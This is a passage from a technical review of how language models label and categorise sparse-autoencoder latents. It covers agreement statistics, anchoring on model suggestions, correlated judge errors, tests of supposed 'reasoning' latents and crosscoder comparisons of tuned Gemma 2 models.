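Two graduate students in computational linguistics categorised 500 latents per layer, 100 from each of GPT-4's categories. According to the paper, kappa was 0.81, disagreement was 14%, and the students relabelled 11% of the "semantic" latents.

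The table it cites for these percentages shows lower agreement. It covers one layer of GPT-2 XL, where the students and GPT-4 agree on 393 of 500 latents. That is 21% disagreement and a kappa of (0.786 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.73. The students relabelled 18% of the "semantic" latents. The overall kappa should be close to the average of the kappas for individual categories, which also fit 0.73 better than 0.81. They are 0.83 for syntactic, 0.80 for lexical, 0.78 for semantic, 0.74 for prediction and 0.58 for other. The 0.81 might instead describe agreement between the two students. Oddly, the students also ended up with exactly 100 latents in every category, as GPT-4 had, despite moving 107 of them.

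Even 0.73 is substantial agreement, but the categories are very broad. GPT-4 labelled 41% of the latents in that layer "semantic", and a capability taxonomy would have to divide these much more finely. When the students corrected a "semantic" label, they changed it to "other" half the time, so in those cases GPT-4 had found a shared meaning where the students saw no consistent pattern.

People can also agree that a description fits a latent but disagree about how to classify it. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged 40 latents. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the interpretation was plausible (kappa 0.83), but only 70% of the time on which label described the relationship between the latent's input and output roles (kappa 0.58).

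### Seeing the model's answer first

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, sorted latents into categories such as "causal reasoning", "positive behaviors" and "instruction". GPT-4o suggested categories for each latent, and two experts then made their own choices using the activating texts and GPT-4o's suggestions. The two experts agreed with each other on 84.2% of latents (kappa 0.79), and a third expert settled the rest.

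This kappa measures agreement between the two experts, not between the experts and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's suggestions may have raised it. Suppose two experts working alone would agree on 60 latents out of 100 and disagree on the other 40, which could fit several categories. If both accept GPT-4o's suggestion for 24 of those 40, they agree on 84. With chance agreement at 25%, roughly the level implied by the paper's figures, kappa rises from 0.47 to 0.79. Agreement would rise just as much if all 24 suggestions were wrong.

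Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion anchoring. The figures 60 and 24 are invented. Nobody knows how much anchoring affected Mai and colleagues' result, because they had no comparison group that worked without suggestions.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied a different task, coding chat messages, and had three people code each message without seeing the model's codes. The kappa among the three people was 0.61, using a version of the statistic for more than two annotators, and the model's kappa with their majority was 0.57. So the model agreed with people about as much as they agreed with one another. These values may be lower because the task was harder, rather than because anchoring was absent, but they at least compare the model with independent judgements.

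### DECODE

Checking thousands of latents by hand takes too long. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe an interactive tool in which experts judge a small number of latents and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. They tried it on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B.

Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote a label for every latent. Each label has three scores (fuzzing, detection and embedding similarity), so a latent has nine scores in all. The tool also measures how far the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases, clusters phrases with similar meanings, and gives each explainer a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases. The consensus score is

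S = (1/3) Σ_k W_k (E_k − 1) / 2

where E_k is the number of explainers with a phrase in cluster k and W_k is the total weight of the phrases in it. If each label is a single phrase, the score is 1 when all three match, 1/3 when two match and 0 when none do.

Three interpretability researchers used this information and 20 activating texts per latent to assign one of five diagnostic categories. The categories describe how well the labelling worked, not what the latent represents. The table shows each researcher's final totals, with the number of latents they labelled by hand in brackets.

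| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels capture the shared pattern | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, domain or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
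| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

The experts' totals for the two largest categories are similar, with 43% to 46% of latents classed as noisy. If those figures are right, a pipeline that has to categorise every latent would assign thousands of incoherent ones to a category. The totals for "missed syntax" vary far more, from 70 to 1,187. The classifier extrapolated these two totals from three hand labels in one case and six in the other.

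To test the labels, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 latents that at least one expert had labelled by hand. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 combines precision (P), the share of latents assigned to a category that belong there, and recall (R), the share of the category's true members that the annotator found, as 2PR / (P + R). The experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29.

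The reference labels are open to question. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each labelled the 233 latents, and the author then read Claude's reasons before choosing the final labels. The author didn't see the experts' labels, but could have been influenced by Claude's. Kim and colleagues say that the final labels reflect the author's interpretation of the categories rather than independent ground truth. The set also contains only 16 "missed syntax" and 11 "missed context" latents, although each of these categories counts for a fifth of the macro-F1.

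The classifier may do better on ordinary latents than these scores suggest, because the tool selects ambiguous cases for the experts to label. Combining all three experts' labels raised macro-F1 to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's full set of hand and classifier labels. But every latent in the reference set has at least one hand label, so this result isn't evidence about the other 16,151 latents.

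People were most useful for recognising incoherent latents. A baseline using automated measures alone identified only 10% of the noisy latents and classified 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. The experts didn't fully agree with one another (pairwise kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.66), mainly because some were stricter than others about what counted as well-explained.

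The study also has a small amount of direct evidence of anchoring. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the activating texts. For one latent, the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matches in the texts and rejected the labels. The expert then looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same happened with two other latents. The other two experts studied the texts first and reversed no decisions in this way. Here anchoring made the expert reject good labels, so it doesn't always increase agreement with a model.

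### Biases in the model's choices

Researchers sometimes suspect that language models tend to label latents by topic rather than by grammar or spelling, as when an explainer labelled the "buff" latent as buffers. Category checks provide only weak evidence of this bias. One DECODE expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than meanings, but the difference between 16 missed-syntax latents and 11 missed-context ones is too small to show a bias. In the table from Guo and colleagues, the students moved 7 of 100 "semantic" latents to the syntactic or lexical categories and 8 of 200 in the other direction. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports the opposite bias. When the top texts were nearly identical, the explainer described the literal wording they shared. The direction of the bias probably depends on which texts the model is shown.

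A label that is too general leaves the category to guesswork. The label "technical terms" could belong under "code generation", "science" or "factual knowledge". In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, DeepSeek and the researcher both sorted Neuronpedia's labels, so if a label was too general or wrong, they could agree on a category that didn't fit the latent. Annotators need to see the activating texts to catch such errors.

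An error in a description can also carry over to the category when the same model produces both. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote each description and chose its category in a single response, so a mistaken description could easily have led to a matching category. In DECODE, Llama 3.1 70B was one of three explainers and the only language model that scored the labels, so it could have favoured its own. Kim and colleagues argue that yes-or-no tests limit any such preference, but they didn't measure it. The earlier FADE comparison suggests that the preference may be small, but a model could still repeat its own mistake when choosing a category.

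The wording of the prompt can influence which categories the language model assigns. *SAE Interprets MoE* gives the model each latent's layer and tells it that early layers tend to respond to specific tokens, middle layers to abstract concepts, and late layers to the next token, so a count of abstract latents by layer would partly reflect the prompt. The size of each category also depends on how the categories are defined. Guo and colleagues define a "prediction" latent by a correlation with the model's uncertainty, and raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced that category from 24% of latents to 11%, while "semantic" grew from 37% to 44%.

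A category can even have different names in the prompt and the results. *The Anatomy of Alignment* reports on "style" latents, but the DeepSeek prompt used the term "formatting-related" and gave numbered lists as an example. Latent 7,041 would clearly count as formatting-related if its label were "numbered lists", but might not if the label were "numbered step-by-step instructions".

The order of the category list could also affect which category the model assigns, but there is little evidence about this for latents. The brain study's prompt to GPT-4 listed "semantic" first and "other" last, and none of the paper's three checks for labelling bias changed that order. Shuffling the list and repeating the assignment on a few hundred latents would be a simple test.

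### When people disagree too

Researchers use language models to annotate much more than latents. Mousi and colleagues had ChatGPT label groups of words from BERT in 2023, and researchers in other fields have since tried models on interviews, political texts and ethnographies. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The best F1 for the main set of ritual features was 0.41. The models did better on features the texts state outright, such as dancing or a funeral, than on features an annotator has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

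Two people had coded every text for six kinds of synchronised behaviour. They agreed 89% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.57. Kappa was 0.92 for singing together but 0.25 for general movement. The models tended to do better on behaviours where the people agreed more, with a correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and model F1. With only six behaviours, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible that unclear categories are harder for both people and models to apply.

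People and models made different mistakes. On average, people missed 51% of the cases where a behaviour was present and wrongly reported it in 4% of the cases where it was absent. Most of the models wrongly reported behaviours more often. Qwen's errors on personality latents were similar, but DeepSeek missed most of the style latents in Gemma 2 9B, so models don't always assign too many latents to a category. Goodall and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Newer models may do better, but they won't resolve disagreements caused by a vague definition.

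If the same pattern holds for latents, "code generation" should be easier to assign than "reasoning" or "instruction following", because code is visible in the text. Two people should independently label a sample of latents before anyone tests a model on it. If their kappa is 0.3, the category definitions need revising, and a model that agrees with one of them is mostly matching that person's habits.

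### Errors that models share

Many researchers check one model's categories with another model because that costs much less than hiring people. Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus recategorise 200 latents, and its kappa with GPT-4 was 0.84. The paper's table gives a lower kappa, 0.73, between GPT-4 and the students. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models can't rule out a shared blind spot.

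Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Across ten language-model judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, the figure the paper reports. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

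Using stronger models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among high-accuracy frontier judges, including judges from different companies. Using a different kind of model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models that only choose among preset answers, including Jev, the scorer in Chen's study. The judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

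The ethnographic study seems to contradict this, since its models had an average kappa of only 0.23 with one another, less than half the figure for people. But some of those models were very small, and one reported nearly every behaviour in nearly every text. Their disagreement is probably due more to poor annotation than to independent judgement.

Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. If GPT-4 and Claude choose different categories for a latent, at least one is wrong or the categories overlap, so a person should check it. The category may still be wrong when they agree, so people should also check some of those latents. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. For a taxonomy, those examples would be latents that people categorized by reading the activating texts, without seeing any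 model's answer.

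## Does a latent filed under a capability track that capability?

When careful annotators all file latent 7,041 under "instruction following", they have agreed about a set of texts. A capability table makes a claim about the model. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

1. The latent is active on documents that contain instructions.
2. It responds to the instructions themselves, rather than to something that usually comes with them.
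3. The documents show the skill in use and don't merely mention it.
4. The latent also affects the output when the model itself follows an instruction.
5. Without the latent, the model would follow instructions less well.

Labels and categories are evidence for the first step only. The other steps can fail in different ways. A latent may respond to a cue, such as the numbers in front of a recipe's instructions. It may respond to a topic, such as chess, even in a tournament news report that takes no skill at chess to write. Or it may help the model recognise a kind of text without helping to produce it, just as many people can tell Finnish from Hungarian without speaking either.

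A language model predicts the next token at every point in a text it reads, so recognition and production are more closely linked in a model than in a person. A latent that is active on code is therefore available when the model predicts what code comes next. To find out whether the model uses the latent, researchers have to alter it and see whether the model's predictions change.

### One hundred candidates for "reasoning"

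Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for latents that track reasoning. They required a latent to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when the reasoning is reworded.

They found candidates by contrast, as most such studies do. One set of reasoning texts came from s1K, a collection of hard mathematics problems with worked answers, and another from a collection of general questions. The comparison texts came from the Pile. The team took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

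d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The top 100 latents became the candidates. In the main experiments their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium to large difference, and a taxonomy built from the same texts could easily file them under "reasoning". But the selection depended heavily on which reasoning texts were used. For the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the mathematics list and the general-question list had only 11 to 32 latents in common.

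The next test was token injection. For each candidate, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting them at the start or scattering them, and kept the one with the largest effect. They again measured the effect with Cohen's d, this time between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without.

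The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking method. The table gives the range across configurations for each model, leaving out two that changed only the ranking method.

| Model | Large effect (d of at least 0.8) | Any effect (d of at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
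| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The paper's headline figure, that a few inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidates, covers the first three models and counts weak effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a passage with insertions would have a higher activation than one without about 56% of the time at a d of 0.2 and 71% at 0.8, compared with 50% for no effect. Chance is unlikely to explain many of the weak effects, since 500 passages per group give d a standard error of only about 0.06, but "activates" is a strong word for them. Almost none of the candidates for the Gemma 2 models showed a large effect.

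Absolute activations show the effect of the insertions more clearly. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation across candidates was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with a few words inserted, and 558 on real reasoning, so the insertions produced nearly all of the increase seen on real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a more typical candidate the insertions produced about a third of that increase.

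### Counterexamples written by a language model

The team took up to 20 candidate latents per configuration that barely responded to inserted words, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for evidence that they didn't track reasoning. Gemini received the texts and tokens that activated a latent most strongly and generated a hypothesis about what the latent responded to. It then wrote texts that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the suspected pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict on the latent.

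None of the 248 latents tested in the main experiments met the criteria for reasoning, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 126 checks on other models and with other ranking methods gave the same result.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left if she starts with 7 and gives 4 away. It was also strongly active on a first-person account of stocking an office break room, full of words like "first", "next" and "thoroughly". The latent was inactive when Gemini restated the sticker problem as plain arithmetic. Another candidate latent responded to the words "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step plans for tasks such as packing china and ironing shirts.

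These examples are good evidence against the label "reasoning", but the test is strict. Someone who works out how to pack fragile china is arguably reasoning, and a latent for planning should activate on that text. Some of the paraphrases are also questionable because they omit deliberation. The original passages include the writer deciding what to consider first, but Gemini's versions often keep only the conclusions. For example, a passage about choosing which uses of machine learning to discuss becomes a list of uses in healthcare. A latent that tracked deliberation should be inactive on that list.

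It's also hard to know which latents would have passed, because Ma and colleagues didn't run the same procedure on latents for simpler concepts, such as a famous bridge. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three exceptions, so it might have discredited many of those too. The 64-token limit works against any latent that follows a longer argument. Ma and colleagues also tested latents one at a time, and they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out reasoning spread over many latents. The chunk-level latent for backtracking mostly still worked without cue words like "wait", which suggests that some autoencoders can do better.

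The strictness matters less for a capability table than it seems, because even on a generous reading, many of these candidate latents respond to phrases like "first, I need to". A new model that used such phrases more often could gain latents labelled "reasoning" without reasoning any better.

The paper's steering experiment adds little. The team strengthened three of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, and tested the model on two sets of questions. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another, though the abstract calls the changes minimal. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests the intervention damaged the model's output generally. The team used only one strength, twice the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. They didn't switch the latents off,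 which would have tested more directly whether the model depends on them.

### Why an autoencoder might prefer cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose that the activation vector during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. The model spreads g at random over k − 1 other directions, so the typical size along each one is b/√(k − 1). An L1 penalty with weight λ then shrinks the activation along every direction by λ/2, and removes any that was smaller than that to begin with.

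With a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning varies along 4 directions, the variation along each has a typical size of 0.5, and about half of the total variation, measured by squared size, survives. If it varies along 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, so most values fall below the cut-off of 0.2 and only about 1% of the variation survives. The team proves that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and that a TopK autoencoder has a similar problem.

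The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends largely on its assumptions. In this model, the cue is the only thing that all reasoning has in common, so the autoencoder has no general reasoning direction to find. If there were one, the same calculation would preserve it as well as it preserves the cue. The argument therefore explains how an autoencoder could lose a skill that takes many forms. Whether reasoning is such a skill is an empirical question, and the team presents the model only as motivation for its experiments.

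### A strong latent with the wrong label

Ma's candidates were statistically linked to reasoning texts, but it was unclear what the link meant. In other cases the link is clear and the label is wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a place is in Italy or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to answer from Gemma 2 9B's activations. Overall, probes that used latents did no better than standard methods.

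The team then looked for the single best latent for each task and had GPT-4o label it. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUROC of the best latent | What the latent seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Is this connected with Italy? | 0.989 | Italian things, though the label is "names of researchers and scientific authors" |
| Did this headline appear during the Obama administration? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |
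| Did ChatGPT write this text? | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |

The Italy latent would go under "science" or "academic writing" in a taxonomy. Perhaps many of the texts given to GPT-4o contained Italian scientists' names, and its label described their profession instead of their nationality. Detection with random inactive texts might not reveal this error, because "names of researchers" would fit the active texts well enough.

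The headline latent, by contrast, may well be labelled accurately, but it has no obvious connection to the task. The team picked the best of 128 latents for each task, and among that many, one will often separate two groups of texts for an incidental reason. The reason was easy to find for the ChatGPT latent. In that dataset, texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and texts by people in a space. Selecting latents by how well they distinguish a capability's texts from others could therefore fill a whole category with latents that do so for incidental reasons.

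A correct label can also be broader than what the latent tracks. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The latent was less active on the phrase in all 15 other languages tested than in English, and inactive on the French. "Mentions of living rooms" is a natural label for this latent, but it doesn't indicate that the latent mostly tracks an English phrase. Latents for skills could have similar limits, and an explainer that sees mostly English documents could not detect them.

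### What a latent responds to and what it causes

Even a perfect description of a latent's inputs doesn't tell us its effects. Labels can also describe the inputs inaccurately. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active on 64% of the test phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons.

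The causal test used tasks that depend on a single concept. In a task about years, for example, the model might be given "The year after 2023 is" and answer 2024. The researchers then replaced the activity of selected neurons with the values they had for the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely followed the concept did much better, so the layer did contain the information, but the labels were poor at identifying which neurons held it. The test used neurons in an old model, and latents may do better. Comparison with randomly chosen units is still a good standard for any claim that a labelled unit contributes to a skill.

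Work on steering has since found a similar gap for latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes input latents, whose activity reflects the text the model has read, from output latents, whose direction affects what it writes. One input latent is strongly active on the word "primary", but strengthening it a lot made the model repeat the word "school" rather than discuss primary things. Strengthening an output latent by a suitable amount produced fluent text on a consistent theme. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the latents most strongly associated statistically with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer a model towards it.

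*From Input to Output* uses an agent called DAFI to write one label for what activates a latent, another for what the latent promotes, and a third for how the two are connected. To test the input label, DAFI writes texts that should activate the latent and similar texts that shouldn't. To test the output label, it strengthens the latent and checks which tokens become more or less likely. A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5. If any part fails, DAFI revises it, for up to ten rounds.

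The researchers ran the agent on 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, and 215 got good labels for both the text they are active on and the words they promote. For 29.3% of these, the two labels meant the same thing. For example, one latent is active on building materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the meanings differed but were related. One latent is active on tourism and promotes the names of destinations, and another is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "cruel". The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection between the two labels. For example, one latent is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

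The labels differ in 70.7% of cases, but many of the differences are small. For example, tourism and tourist destinations would belong in the same category in almost any taxonomy. Separating "same" from "related" also takes judgement, and the team made these judgements with a language model's help and then reviewed them. To check the agent's scores for its explanations of the connection, two researchers separately rated 40 latents without seeing those scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the agent's. This is good evidence that people find the explanations convincing, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 70.7%.

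Latents like the ones for "alone" and "progress" are awkward to place in a capability table. A taxonomy built from activating documents would file the "progress" latent under something like "planning" or "project management", but its measured effect is on spelling and word choice. If a category is supposed to describe what a model can do, a label based on the latent's effect on output is arguably more relevant than one based on activating documents, but most taxonomies never collect output labels.

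### Do better labels mean more useful latents?

If labels described what latents do, autoencoders with better labels should be easier to steer with. Wang and colleagues studied 90 autoencoders and found only a weak relationship between label quality and steering, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active latents per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520. Each group had 15 autoencoders, so the negative correlation is compatible with no relationship.

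The team then selected latents without using their labels. They strengthened each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. The latents with the largest change in C, in either direction, were the best for steering. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale that goes up to 2. So a measure that ignores meaning altogether found more effective latents, though even these had modest scores.

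After this selection, label scores no longer predicted how much an autoencoder had improved (the correlation was −0.07). This is weak evidence for the paper's view that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective latents. The improvement is a percentage of each autoencoder's original steering score, so those that started low had more room to gain. Autoencoders with good labels tended to start slightly higher, which by itself would lower the correlation. The study also compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a latent with a good label steers better than one with a bad label in the same autoencoder, which someone counting latents would want to know.

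A latent could be essential to a skill but useless for steering if the skill depends on it together with dozens of others.

### A category with an answer key

Researchers have checked latents against independent labels for one kind of category, parts of speech. Bondielli and colleagues used the GUM treebank, which contains about 252,000 English words in 14,353 sentences, from academic papers to social media posts. Every word already had a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or determiner, assigned under a standard scheme that does not depend on language models.

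The latents passed several tests. A classifier restricted to the 498 selected latents correctly tagged 89% of the words in new sentences, but only 23% when the team replaced all 498 with randomly chosen ones. The team also checked whether a classifier using the full set of latents was just memorising which words are nouns. They gave every distinct word a random tag and retrained the classifier, so that it could succeed only by memorising words. Its accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% for the real tags.

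The team also built simple sentences and varied one thing at a time. Adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activated more of the latents for adjectives, as it should. On average, the groups detected 94% of the tags present in these sentences, but only 19% of their detections were correct, because each group was also active on many other kinds of word.

This is a success, but it establishes less than a capability table implies. The categories matched groups of latents, and no single latent corresponded to "noun". The classifier reached 88% both with latents and with the model's token embeddings, which no layer has processed yet. The team didn't intervene on the latents, so even here nobody has shown that the model uses them for grammar.

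The treebank made the check possible. It tags every word, so it includes cases where a latent should be inactive as well as cases where it should be active. The people who assigned the tags never saw a latent, so the explainer's mistakes can't affect the tags. Because part of the treebank was set aside, the team could choose latents on some sentences and test them on others.

No comparable collection of annotated text exists for "instruction following" or "reasoning", and annotating more text wouldn't fully solve the problem. Annotators can tell whether a word is a noun from its sentence, but they can't tell whether a model can reason from a passage alone, because that depends on what the model does with problems it hasn't seen. A correct proof might come from reasoning or from memory. Annotators could mark passages that look like reasoning, but a latent that matched their marks perfectly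 might still be responding to the style.

Testing whether a latent tracks a capability would require data on when the model succeeds and fails at the relevant tasks. The competency-gap method partly does this by relating latents to right and wrong benchmark answers, but the questions a model gets wrong also differ in topic and wording from those it gets right. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem would hold the question fixed. Researchers could then switch off the latents filed under the capability and see whether success rates fall further than when they switch off equally active latents from outside that category. This is feasible for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For instruction following, it would work for requests like "use exactly three paragraphs" but much less well for requests like "be tactful".

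## How far do small counts and wrong labels change a published result?

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B using the full procedure, from top-activating documents to category counts. It reported that extra training increased instruction following by 151.7% and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%. The first figure comes from two latents in one model and four in the other, and the second from four and one.

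### Two tuned models and their shared base

The two models are Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned version, and the same model after further training with SimPO, a method that uses pairs of answers to train a model towards the preferred one. The SimPO version scores higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Voters may reward style, so Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become more capable or only more appealing.

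They began with a crosscoder trained on layer 20 of both models, with 114,688 latents and 200 million tokens of web text and chats. For each latent, they compared the lengths of its two directions, d₁ for the first model and d₂ for the second:

Δ = ½ × ( (‖d₂‖ − ‖d₁‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖) + 1 )

A latent found only in the first model has a Δ of 0, one found only in the second has a Δ of 1, and equal lengths give 0.5. Most latents had a Δ between 0.3 and 0.6, and none was below 0.1 or above 0.9. The only direct comparison of the two models therefore found no latents specific to either. Boughorbel and colleagues think the likely explanation is that SimPO adjusts surface preferences without adding new representations. On their conference poster, they add that the type of crosscoder may be partly responsible.

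They then trained two crosscoders, each comparing one of the tuned models with Gemma-2-9b-pt, the base model of both. This gave 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model.

The new design measures something different, because each list describes what tuning added to the base model. The SimPO model has been through all of the other model's instruction tuning, so the two lists should overlap heavily. The lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, so a latent could be missing from one list because of chance in training, even if the two models are identical in that respect.

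### Latent scaling

A direction with almost no length in the base model doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can produce a false difference:

- In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty cuts its base direction to zero. The concept is then left in the base model's reconstruction error.
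- In latent decoupling, other latents rebuild the concept in the base model, so the latent under study looks specific to the tuned one.

Their test, latent scaling, measures how much of a latent can still be found in the base model's error and in its reconstruction. Let d be the latent's direction in the tuned model, f_i its activation on token i, and y_i the vector to be explained. The multiplier β that fits best, in the sense of least squares, is

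β = Σ f_i (d · y_i) / ( ‖d‖² Σ f_i² )

The ratio of the base model's β to the tuned model's β is near 0 for a latent specific to the tuned model and near 1 for a shared one. Minder and colleagues require a ratio below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

Suppose d has length 1 and the latent's activations on two tokens are 2 and 1. If the base model's errors along d are 0.2 and 0.1, its β is (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 5, or 0.1. The tuned model's β should be about 1, because the calculation leaves the latent's own contribution in that model's error. The ratio of the base β to the tuned β is therefore about 0.1, so the latent passes. If the base model's errors were 1 and 0.5, the ratio would be about 0.5, which indicates shrinkage.

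In Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, and most of them failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and has no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Boughorbel and colleagues used both BatchTopK and latent scaling, so their 113 and 92 latents are probably more trustworthy than latents selected by length alone.

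A crosscoder can still miss differences, because a shared latent helps to reconstruct both models' activations, while a model-specific latent helps with only one model's. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) measured how much of the behavioural gap between base and chat models a crosscoder captured. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference recovered 60% of the gap, but the part it failed to reconstruct also recovered 60%. An autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations recovered 88%. A repeat of the direct comparison with the SimPO model might be more sensitive if it used this kind of autoencoder.

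### Labels from Claude 3 Opus

Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, read the top-activating documents for each latent. It wrote a label of one to five words, a longer description and a confidence rating. A second prompt grouped the descriptions into 30 categories, which the team combined into seven classes. (A manuscript of the paper on the website of Boughorbel and colleagues' institute gives 31 categories in the text but lists 30.)

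The paper prints the labelling prompt, which has no inactive documents for contrast and doesn't mention marking the active tokens. It reports no detection scores, no second annotator and no human check of the labels or categories, and it doesn't use the confidence ratings. It cites earlier work to support the method, including papers by Mousi and colleagues and by Paulo and colleagues.

Leaving the active tokens unmarked could matter a lot for these latents. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. An explainer that sees whole conversations without the active tokens marked might describe the conversations' topic instead of the markers. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tend to be polysemantic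 and active on many tokens, which makes them hard to interpret. The chat-specific latents from Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret, so this may be less of a problem here.

### From percentages to counts

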